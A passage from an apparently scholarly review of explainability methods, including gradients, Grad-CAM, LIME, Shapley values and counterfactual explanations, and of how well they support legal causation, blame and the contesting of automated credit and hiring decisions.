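| Cause in this case | Needed for individual claims, less so for claims about a general practice | Needed, along with patterns across incidents | Needed |
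| Comparison with a norm | Needed, except under strict liability | Needed to judge safety practice, but not to assign blame | Needed to contest the decision, but not to reapply |
| Connection to a choice | Needed to prove fault, and often to show that a safer design was available | Needed to recommend changes | Seldom needed |
| Reliability under challenge | Essential, because the other side will attack it | Needed, though a provisional finding can justify a precaution | Needed, but an authority or court may have to check it |

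What a regulator needs depends on its task. To object to Svea Ekonomi's blanket age limit, Finland's data protection authority needed a norm for how lenders should judge applicants, but it did not need to know what caused any one refusal.

A regulator or court that knows what it needs may still have a choice of explanations at different levels of detail. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one correct way to divide a neural network into parts, and think the best division depends on what people want to use it for. A division that helps an engineer control a model's outputs may therefore be little help to a judge deciding whether the model's developer was careless.

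## Saliency maps and feature attributions

An engineer who wants to know why a model made a decision usually starts by asking which inputs mattered most. Saliency maps and feature attributions address this by scoring each input, such as a pixel, a word or an applicant's debts. The methods calculate these scores in different ways, so anyone who relies on a score in a dispute has to know what it measures.

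### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest score is the gradient. For an input *xᵢ*, it is the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*, the rate at which the output changes when *xᵢ* changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. A neural network is a chain of simple functions, so software can find the derivatives for all the inputs in one pass by working backwards through the layers. Colouring each pixel of an image by the size of its derivative produces a saliency map.

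Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's chance of default at 24%, and the derivative with respect to her debts is 0.3 percentage points per €1,000. Another €1,000 of debt would raise the estimate to about 24.3%. She probably wants to know what the estimate would be if she had no debts, but she can't work that out from the derivative, because it may change as her debts fall. In a model with hard cut-offs, the derivative is usually zero even for the inputs that decided the outcome.

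The Integrated Gradients method partly avoids this problem. The user picks a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image. To score each feature *xᵢ*, the method averages the gradient with respect to *xᵢ* along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two values of *xᵢ*. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′).

Grad-CAM makes heat maps for image networks, using a late layer instead of the pixels. In one common network, that layer contains 512 grids of 7 × 7 numbers, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the chosen label's score with respect to every number in a grid *Aₖ* and averages these gradients into a weight *αₖ*. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero:

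heat map = max(0, Σₖ *αₖAₖ*)

Finally, it stretches the result to the size of the image. If the image is 224 pixels wide, each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels. A heat map from the crewless ship's camera could therefore show that the detector responded to something near the fishing boat, but might not show whether that was the hull or the glare beside it.

### LIME

LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") needs no access to a model's inner layers. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out patches of a photograph, and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model *g* to the results by minimising

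Σ *π*(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + a penalty for complexity,

where each *z* is an altered copy and *π*(*z*) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. The user decides how to alter the copies and how quickly the weight falls with distance, and both choices affect the scores.

### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, treats a model's inputs as the team. If there are *d* inputs and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in the set *S* are present, the Shapley value of input *i* is

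*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the difference *i* makes when it joins *S*. The first is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With 30 inputs there are over half a billion such sets, so software usually estimates the sum or exploits the structure of a particular type of model.

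Most models can't run with an input missing, so someone has to decide what to put in its place. Sarpong and Commey describe three common choices. The user can use a value from a fixed baseline case, average over values from a dataset, or average only over values that occur together with the inputs that are present. The two averages agree only if the inputs are independent.

The choice of average matters in discrimination cases. Suppose a lender's model uses only postcode and refuses everyone from a flagged one. Half of all applicants live in flagged postcodes, and they are exactly the applicants who belong to a particular ethnic group. For a refused applicant, averaging over the whole dataset gives postcode a score of 1/2 and ethnicity 0. Averaging only over values that occur together gives each of them 1/4, because the applicant's ethnicity is enough to predict the refusal. An expert who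 wants to know what the model used should choose the first average, because the second gives ethnicity a nonzero score even though the model never receives it.

### A refusal with two sufficient grounds

Now suppose a model refuses anyone who has both high debt and short employment, and also anyone from a flagged postcode. One applicant has all three features. A refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0. The baseline is someone with none of the three features, whom the model would approve. The features can be added to this baseline one at a time in six different orders.

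| Order of joining | Feature that turns approval into refusal |
|---|---|
| Debt, employment, postcode | Employment |
| Debt, postcode, employment | Postcode |
| Employment, debt, postcode | Debt |
| Employment, postcode, debt | Postcode |
| Postcode, debt, employment | Postcode |
| Postcode, employment, debt | Postcode |

Postcode makes the difference in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Debt and employment get 1/6 each.

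These scores depend on which applicant is used as the baseline. If the baseline applicant also has a short employment history, debt and postcode get 1/2 each and employment gets 0. If the baseline applicant lives in a flagged postcode, the model refuses that person too, and all three scores are 0. A lender that compared the applicant with her neighbours could truthfully report that her postcode contributed nothing.

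LIME's scores also vary with how it weights the feature combinations. If it gives all eight combinations equal weight, the coefficients are 1/4 for debt, 1/4 for employment and 3/4 for postcode. If it gives nearly all the weight to copies that differ from the applicant in at most one feature, the coefficients are close to zero, because the model refuses all of those copies.

The legal tests from earlier give different answers again. None of the three features passes the but-for test, because changing any one of them leaves the refusal in place. All three pass the NESS test, because debt and employment are sufficient for refusal together but not alone, and postcode is sufficient by itself. Halpern objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the NESS test leaves "sufficient" undefined, but here, with a written rule and three yes-or-no features, anyone can check sufficiency by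 listing the combinations.

Chockler and Halpern wanted a measure with more than two values, so in *Responsibility and Blame* they defined a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is again the fewest other changes that make the cause decisive. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter has a degree of 1, because any one of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the loan case, postcode becomes decisive if the applicant's debt is low, and debt and employment each become decisive if her postcode is unflagged. Each of these features needs one other change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

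| Measure | High debt | Short employment | Flagged postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No | No |
| NESS test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Shapley value (baseline with none of the three) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

The but-for test changes one feature and keeps the rest of the case the same. The NESS test requires only one sufficient set that includes the feature, however many other sets there are. The degree of responsibility depends on the fewest changes needed to make a feature decisive but, as *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) points out, not on how many different sets of changes would do so. Postcode could become decisive in two ways, if the applicant's debt were lower or if her employment were longer, while debt could become decisive in only one. The Shapley value averages over all the orders in which features can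 be added, so it gives postcode more weight than debt.

Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021) discuss a three-player game with the same structure in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*. One player belongs to both of the groups that could have prevented the outcome, yet Chockler and Halpern's measure gives all three players 1/2. Baier, Funke and Majumdar therefore prefer a measure based on the Shapley value, which reflects that player's greater power. But this measure doesn't show what would have got the applicant her loan, because changing the highest-scoring feature alone would have made no difference.

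### If the lender may not use postcode

Suppose the law forbids lenders to use postcode. The lender will reply, correctly, that it would have refused this applicant anyway. If her claim requires but-for causation, she has to show that she would have got the loan without the postcode flag, which she can't do.

In American employment law, the outcome can depend on which test of causation applies. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's view that the words "because of" in Title VII, the main federal statute, incorporate the "simple" and "traditional" but-for standard. An employee can also win under Title VII by proving that a protected characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves it would have made the same decision anyway, it owes no damages, but a court can still declare that it broke the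 law and order it to stop. Under a similar rule for lending, the refused applicant could establish a violation but would get no compensation for the loan if the lender proved it would have refused anyway.

A regulator enforcing a ban on using postcodes has an easier task, because the lender breaks the rule by letting the postcode flag count at all, even if it had other grounds for refusing a particular person. Removing the flag would help people who were refused only because of their postcode, though this applicant would still be refused.

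None of these results depends on the 2/3 figure. That figure does not mean that two-thirds of the refusal was unlawful, and a court would have no reason to award her two-thirds of her loss.

### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some popular saliency maps hardly depended on the model. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and recomputed the maps after each step. By the end, each network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that explained the trained network should have changed.

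Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same throughout. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. For these networks, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images, such as most of a handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

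Integrated Gradients gave a less clear result. Viewers could still make out the photographed bird in the saliency map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the correlation between the original and new attribution scores had fallen to zero almost immediately. A judge who saw only the map could not have noticed that the scores had changed.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the task. When an image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified check. So a method that fails the test on one task may still be useful on another.

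Researchers continue to use the check, and some newer methods fail it. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that maps from one of its own methods had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the weights in the last three layers were randomized. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) found that, for a network that steers a car, the correlation fell from 1.00 to 0.56 when every layer was randomized. A crash investigator with such a map would know that it depended substantially on what the network had learned, but that an untrained network would have produced some of the same pattern. Even a correlation of zero would not prove that the map had identified the right cause.

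### Impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that when an attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are, a positive score does not reliably show that increasing an input raises the output, and a score of zero does not reliably show that the input makes no difference. People often read scores in these ways. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's own function.

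For example, models A and B both estimate the chance of default from income alone. Both give 30% at the baseline income of €20,000 and 10% at the applicant's income of €50,000, so completeness requires that income get a score of −20 percentage points in both. But model A's estimate keeps falling as income rises, while model B's reaches its lowest point at €45,000 and rises after that. A pay rise would help the applicant with model A and hurt her with model B, and nobody could tell which from the score.

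Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen at any input and for any score. Someone choosing between two descriptions of the model's local behaviour from the attribution alone can't be sure of doing better than chance. The theorem requires that the input can take a range of values, that the baseline includes cases outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models is flexible enough to contain certain piecewise linear functions. Ordinary neural networks meet the last condition, but linear models don't, and their scores do reveal how the output will change. The theorem also doesn't cover the three yes-or-no features in the refusal example, yet their Shapley values still failed to show what would have reversed the decision.

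The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might work better on the networks people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did well on images. The main experiments changed each feature by up to 10% of its range, and the results were similar for limits between 1% and 50%.

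*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result with credit data. The features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient for the prediction. On two of the three datasets, it found more ways to reverse decisions by changing features outside the top three than by changing any one of the top three.

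Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that relied on the inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. They recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. For a model with ten features whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to the features moves the output by more than 1%. A court needs only one run to check whether a particular change would have reversed a decision.

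### Correlated inputs and retraining

Developers retrain models regularly, and an attribution can change when they do. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete (putting every pair of inputs in order). This is because when two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may rely mostly on one of them after one training run and on the other after the next, so a faithful ranking has to reverse their order. They checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

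One study gives the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 retrainings with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income as the most important factor about half the time and the debt ratio the other half. The study found this kind of instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 models reduced the rate of these ranking flips to below 1%, but interchangeable features were then reported as tied. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring correlated features as a group.

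Caraker and colleagues correctly conclude that a lender's notice to a refused applicant can depend on chance. The notice may still be accurate, because the lender used one particular model to refuse her and SHAP can correctly calculate Shapley values for that model. An average over 25 models would include 24 that played no part in her refusal. But the lender can't truthfully say it chose to weigh income more heavily than debt, since the random seed determined that.

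The instability is more serious for audits. An auditor who looks for stand-ins for race might clear one version of a model and fail another trained on the same data. The auditor could avoid this by testing several retrained versions, if the developer agrees to train them.

### Recent tests and a legal scorecard

Attributions are hard to test because the right answer is usually unknown. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) created known answers with 100 pairs of texts that differed by a deliberate edit. It tested whether SHAP gave high scores to the features inside a language model that the edit had affected. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for removals. An investigator who suspects that a model failed because its input lacked a warning should be especially cautious about such scores.

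*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an explanation still holds when a little more information is added. In one example, LIME selected parts of a photograph that were enough for a network to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle. When the researchers added three more parts of the photograph, the network's answer changed to "coral reef". They propose reporting a stability rate, the share of such small additions that leave the prediction unchanged. An expert witness could easily estimate this rate, because by their formula 738 random additions are enough to get within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, however large the model is.

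Larger vision models do not consistently produce better heat maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares heat maps with the regions they should highlight, including collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* rates ten explanation methods from 1 to 5 on properties such as faithfulness, stability and brevity. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the three researchers then revised every one against the literature. A formula combines the ratings into a score for each article of the AI Act, weighting each property by how strongly the article seems to require it. For Article 86, which covers the right to an explanation of individual decisions, SHAP scored highest with 0.80 out of 1, followed by Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, with 0.68. LIME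 scored 0.40.

SHAP leads largely because it received a perfect rating for faithfulness. That rating is defensible if faithfulness means that exact Shapley values correctly describe how inputs contribute relative to a baseline. It is much harder to defend if an applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, since Bilodeau and colleagues found SHAP close to guessing on such questions. The researchers who scored the methods ran no new experiments on them, and they warn that the scores are meaningful only for comparing these ten methods and do not prove compliance with the Act.

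### What attributions are good for

Engineers who use these methods seldom need to divide credit fairly among a model's inputs. They want to know where to look for a fault, and an imperfect clue can be enough. When Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016, they deliberately trained a bad classifier on photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 students with some training in machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions. Only 3 still did after LIME had highlighted the snow. The students could have confirmed the fault by testing the classifier on a husky in snow, but first they had to suspect that it was relying on the snow.

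Attributions can also expose the use of a forbidden input that a simpler test would miss. The model refuses the applicant even if only her postcode is changed, so resubmitting her form that way would not show that the model uses postcode, but the postcode's Shapley value of 2/3 does. With a fixed baseline, an input that the model ignores scores zero, so a nonzero score, if calculated exactly, proves that the model used the input. As the comparison with her neighbours showed, a score of zero doesn't prove that the model ignored the input, so an auditor should try several baselines before clearing a model.

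*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses a second model, an "inspector", to predict people's protected group from the Shapley values of the original model's decisions about them. If the inspector does better than chance, the original model is treating the groups differently. The inspector was more stable with SHAP than with LIME. An auditor would still have to rule out a lawful reason for the difference, and correlated inputs could make it hard to tell which input caused it.

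The evidence that heat maps help ordinary users is weaker. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly. On everyday images, people who saw only the classifier's confidence were right 84.79% of the time, and heat maps raised this to as much as 88.77%. But one type of heat map, which highlights the most noticeable object in a picture without using the classifier, did about as well as Grad-CAM. The heat maps may have helped by drawing people's attention to the object, while teaching them little about the classifier. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, heat maps did not help.

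### From scores to responsibility

Anyone using an attribution to assign responsibility has to start by choosing a foil, the case to compare the decision with. In SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the foil is the baseline, which software often sets to an average case or a black image that corresponds to no legal standard. An expert can choose a better one. For example, to explain why a lender refused someone it would have approved under a lawful policy, the expert could use an applicant who narrowly passed under that policy.

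Even with a suitable baseline, a high attribution score does not establish that an input was a but-for cause of the output, so the expert should rerun the model with that input changed. Rerunning the model may not be enough when a person made the final decision. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) observes that in disputes such as *Loomis*, an American case about a risk score used in sentencing, courts have asked whether the decision would have been the same without the AI's output. An attribution relates the inputs to the risk score, so it does not show how the score affected the judge's decision.

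An attribution can help show that a lender used postcodes, but the law determines whether that was a breach. Different attribution methods often disagree about the same decision, and a company can manipulate some of them, so an expert's report should state the baseline, the software settings and the results of repeated runs if it is to be reliable under challenge.

The connection to a human choice is the hardest to establish. Suppose a data broker sold the lender the list of flagged postcodes, an outside developer built the model, and a manager at the lender approved it. The postcode's score of 2/3 doesn't mean that the broker deserves two-thirds of the blame, because the broker may have warned that the list was unsuitable for credit decisions, or the manager may have insisted on using it. Miller notes that Chockler and Halpern's measure also applies to events, although experiments have found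 that it predicts fairly well how people assign responsibility within a group.

Chockler and Halpern distinguish blame from responsibility. A doctor whose treatment kills a patient may have a degree of responsibility of 1 and still not be to blame, if the doctor neither knew nor should have known of the danger. The degree of blame depends on what a person believed, or should have believed, before acting. For the broker, the developer and the manager, the evidence of this will be in contracts, emails and test reports. Attribution scores divide credit among a model's inputs, not among the people to whom a court has to assign responsibility.

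## Counterfactual explanations and the challenge to a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have got a rejected applicant her loan, and she can understand it without knowing how the lender's model works. An attribution score can show that the model used her postcode without showing what would have changed the decision.

### Searching for an approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that companies give counterfactual explanations to everyone they make decisions about. A lender might tell a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough to get the loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt had already argued that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation, and the 2017 paper recommended counterfactuals as explanations that companies could still provide without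 disclosing their models.

To find a counterfactual, the software keeps the trained model's weights fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for the input *x*′ that minimises

*λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *x* is the applicant's real data, *y*′ is the score she needs and *d* is the distance between the two inputs. The first term penalises inputs that miss the required score, and the second penalises inputs unlike hers. The software solves the problem repeatedly, giving *λ* a larger value each time, until the score is close enough to *y*′.

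For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x*′) = Σₖ |*xₖ* − *x*′*ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*.

MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is a typical gap between one person's value for feature *k* and the median value. Dividing by it removes the units, so a difference in euros can be added to a difference in years. Absolute differences also tend to favour changing a few features over changing all of them slightly, which keeps the explanation short.

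They tried this on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance-test score and race. For one Black student with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28, the software searched for a change that would raise the prediction to average. When it used squared differences without scaling, it returned a white student with a test score of 28.9 and an absurd grade average of 5.3. The formula above instead produced a white student with the original 3.3 average and a test score of 33.5.

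Both answers show that the network used race. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, even though the same network scored those students. So a counterfactual that doesn't mention a protected characteristic isn't evidence that the model ignored it.

Counterfactual explanations work less well on images. A search for the nearest image with a different label often finds one that differs only by tiny pixel changes that no camera would record. Someone investigating why a ship's detector missed a fishing boat would learn little from those changes.

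### Many changes can be equally near

Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands of euros to twice her years in her current job, and approves anyone who scores at least 40. An applicant who earns €30,000 and has been in her job for three years scores 36. She would have been approved with another €4,000 of income or another two years in the job. Which of these counts as the smaller change depends on how much the lender's other customers differ in income and in time in their jobs.

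| MAD of income | MAD of years in job | Distance of €4,000 more | Distance of two more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,000 | 2 years | 0.5 | 1 |
| €4,000 | 4 years | 1 | 0.5 |
| €4,000 | 2 years | 1 | 1 |

Three lenders with these customers could apply the same rule to the same woman. The first would tell her to earn more and the second to wait. For the third, the two changes count as equal, as does any mixture of them, such as earning €2,000 more and waiting one year. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object that a scale taken from the data has no connection with how much money, time or effort a change would take. They add that whoever chooses among the possible explanations gains power over the applicant. A lender could, for instance, describe the change that would qualify her for its most profitable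 interest rate and not mention a cheaper loan.

Ties also occur in the earlier case of the applicant with high debt, short employment and a flagged postcode. No single change would have got her approved. The smallest changes that would have done so combine a different postcode with either lower debt or longer employment. Both explanations would alert her that the lender used her postcode. But if the lender set its software to keep postcodes fixed because people can't easily move house, the search would find no changes that lead to approval.

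Mothilal, Tan and their co-authors show that the features changed in a smallest counterfactual are together a but-for cause of the model's output. This is an advantage over attribution scores, but it does not make it easier to choose among several such causes. When they used two counterfactual methods to rank features by importance, the rankings often disagreed. On hospital data with more than 200 features, one counterfactual method ranked the triage features first, while LIME ranked the patients' complaints first and SHAP ranked demographic features first.

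The wording of a counterfactual can also be ambiguous. "If you had lived elsewhere" might mean that one other postcode would have led to approval, or that every other postcode would. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, distinguish five types of counterfactual and prove that no method can have all the properties people want. In particular, no method can both provide a counterfactual in every case and guarantee that changing the features it identifies to any other values would change the decision. Nearly all existing tools produce just one of the five types, which requires only that one set of new values would change the decision.

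### Changing the input and changing the world

Suppose the lender tells the applicant about the €4,000, and she takes a new job that pays €34,000. Her years in the job drop to zero, her score falls from 36 to 34, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed another year and received a €2,000 raise, she would have reached 40. Barocas and colleagues use a similar pair of cases. The explanation was true of the model, since an input with the higher income and three years in the job would have passed. But the obvious way to raise her income also reset her years in the job, and the explanation did not include the fact that the lender counted them.

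One solution is to search for the smallest action instead of the nearest input. *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) describes how Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera do this with a causal model, a set of equations for how the features affect one another. In the example, one equation would set years in the job to zero whenever she changes employer. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out that the approach requires knowing the equations completely, which people generally don't, and proposes averaging over many possible causal models.

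Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causal models, which are hard to build and unnecessary for someone checking her file for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes her income does not change her length of employment, so treating the features as independent is reasonable for finding errors in the data, though it can mislead someone planning what to do next.

### Recourse and contestability

Those two uses correspond to recourse, the steps a person can take to get a better decision next time, and contestability, the ability to show that a past decision was wrong and have it revoked. An applicant who seeks recourse treats the refusal as correct and tries to change her own situation. If she contests the refusal, she asks the lender to admit a mistake. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, observe that contesting a decision makes the relationship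 between applicant and lender adversarial, because the lender may prefer that she never find the mistake.

The same fact seldom helps a person both to get a different result and to challenge the decision. The Finnish applicant could not get the loan by knowing that a woman would have got it, but he used that fact to win his case before the tribunal. Huang and Grote imagine Kenji, whom a hiring model rejects. Another year of experience would have got him the job, and so would being white. If the software's formula treats the extra year as the smaller change, the software will report that one. Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the fact about race, because an employer may not use race, however large a change the formula takes it to be. Barocas and colleagues worry that software designed to suggest easy changes will persuade people that they could have controlled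 the outcome when they could not.

### When is a refusal wrong?

In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to specify what a successful challenge must prove. They compare the bank's actual decision with two kinds of correct decision.

| Decision | When it approves |
|---|---|
| Normatively correct | The applicant would in fact repay |
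| Epistemically correct | *p*(*x*) > *τ*, where *p*(*x*) is the true chance that someone with her features repays |
| Actual | *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, where *p̂* is the bank's model and *x̃* is what the bank has on file about her |

The threshold *τ* expresses how much risk the bank accepts. Suppose the bank requires a chance of repayment above 80%. People with the applicant's features repay 90% of the time, but the model estimates her chance at 75%, so the bank refuses the loan. The refusal is epistemically wrong. If she would have lost her job the next month and defaulted, the refusal is still normatively correct, by luck.

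"Normatively correct" here means correct only relative to the bank's own aim of lending to people who repay. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside objections to that aim and to the use of features such as race. They expect applicants to settle most disputes by negotiating with the bank, which will find it hard to reject an argument based on its own principles.

### Why an error nearby is not enough

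Many writers have hoped that people could contest decisions by comparing an explanation with common sense. In an example that Freiesleben and colleagues found in a German credit dataset, their model refused someone who had asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, which seems obviously wrong.

If two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision, and the model approves one and refuses the other, one of the decisions must be wrong, but it may be the approval. In a slightly adapted version of their counterexample, the bank requires a chance of repayment above 50%. The applicant's true chance is 20% and her neighbour's is 26%, but the model doubles both figures, to 40% and 52%. It therefore correctly refuses her and wrongly approves the neighbour. The counterfactual can establish only that there is an error somewhere near her.

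They prove a similar result for LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around the applicant. If the formula fits closely and gives a feature the wrong direction, some of the model's estimates nearby must be wrong. The decisions may still all be right. For example, a model might estimate an 80% chance of repayment for an applicant whose true chance is 60%, and give lower estimates to similar applicants who are slightly more likely to repay. LIME would show the wrong direction, but the bank would be right to approve all of these applicants, as it does.

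Anchors produces rules such as "the model refuses almost everyone with these features". If that group overlaps enough with the people the bank ought to approve, some decision in the overlap is wrong. The counterexample for this method depends on an applicant outside the overlap. An applicant inside it would have a much better case, because she meets a condition sufficient for approval. But that condition alone proves the refusal was wrong, and she needs the Anchor only to notice the conflict.

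The German example used a weak model, a decision tree that the researchers had allowed to grow without limit. It was right about 68% of applicants in a dataset where 70% were good risks. Approving everyone would have been more accurate, so real lenders' models probably contradict common sense less often.

Huang and Grote set a lower standard: a decision is contestable if the applicant can get evidence strong enough to trigger a review, even if it isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By that standard the refusal at 1,344 is contestable, since any loan officer who saw the two results would want to look at the file.

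### Evidence that can overturn a refusal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that could justify reversing the decision. The simplest is proof that the bank used wrong data. For example, the three missed payments that raised the applicant's estimated chance of default from 8% to 24% might have belonged to someone else with the same name. If she proves this and the model approves the corrected application, the bank can defend its refusal only by rejecting its own model's result. To make this case, she has to see the data the bank holds on her and be able to run the model on the corrected data.

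The second kind is a relevant fact that was not among the model's inputs. If software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the features the software used, but it no longer is once the school has seen the drafts. A bank's model can rarely take extra evidence into account, so the applicant has to persuade a person that it matters.

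Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem stating that the best possible predictions lead to no more wrong decisions, on average, when they use more evidence. The proof works for a threshold of 50% but fails for stricter ones. Suppose a bank requires a 90% chance of repayment and approves 100 applicants who each have a 91% chance. Nine default, so the bank makes nine mistakes. New evidence then divides the applicants into 50 people at 86% and 50 at 96%. The bank refuses the first group, 43 of whom would have repaid, and two people in the second group default, which makes 45 mistakes. The bank still benefits from the evidence, because a bank that sets its threshold at 90% presumably regards a default as about nine times as costly as a lost customer. If a lost customer counts as 1 and a default as 9, its losses fall from 81 to 61. But the 43 applicants who would have repaid are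 worse off, because they would have received loans without the new evidence.

The third kind of evidence comes from other models. Developers make many arbitrary choices in training, such as the random seed, and different choices can produce models that perform equally well overall but disagree about particular people. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models and 30 would approve the applicant. At least 30 of the models are then wrong about her, because 30 are wrong if refusal is epistemically correct and 70 are wrong if approval is. Freiesleben and colleagues would therefore estimate the chance that her refusal is epistemically wrong at 30% or more. They assume that the bank's data about her are correct, that its model is a random draw from the same process as the others, and that it has no good reason to think its own model is better.

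That figure describes the risk she ran before the bank had settled on a model. It no longer strictly follows after a refusal, because if refusal was correct, the bank's model got her case right and the 30 approving models got it wrong. A bank that followed the majority would also refuse her, since 70 of the 100 models would. If all 100 agreed, the bound would be zero, even though they might share the same mistake. A split of 30 to 70 is a strong reason to have a person review the case or ask for more evidence, but a weak reason to order the bank to lend.

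Freiesleben and colleagues argue that European law may already entitle people to all three. Their case is fairly good for the first two, since the GDPR lets people correct their data and, when a decision is fully automated, express their point of view. For the third, disagreement among models, they rely on a non-binding recital under which companies should minimise errors.

### What a single counterfactual misses

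Huang and Grote ask whether a counterfactual explanation would help in several cases where someone has good grounds to contest a decision. In one case, Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs with employers that used personality tests. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result but did not affect his work, which he could do with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant might receive the same explanation but have no such reports.

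Discrimination can also depend on a combination of characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Someone who tested one characteristic at a time would miss this. Ten characteristics give 1,023 combinations to test, even if each has only one alternative value.

A model can be accurate in general but wrong about one person. In another of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat. The pattern makes sense, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

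Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for an applicant, she will notice only if her explanation happens to include that ratio. The bank could instead show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

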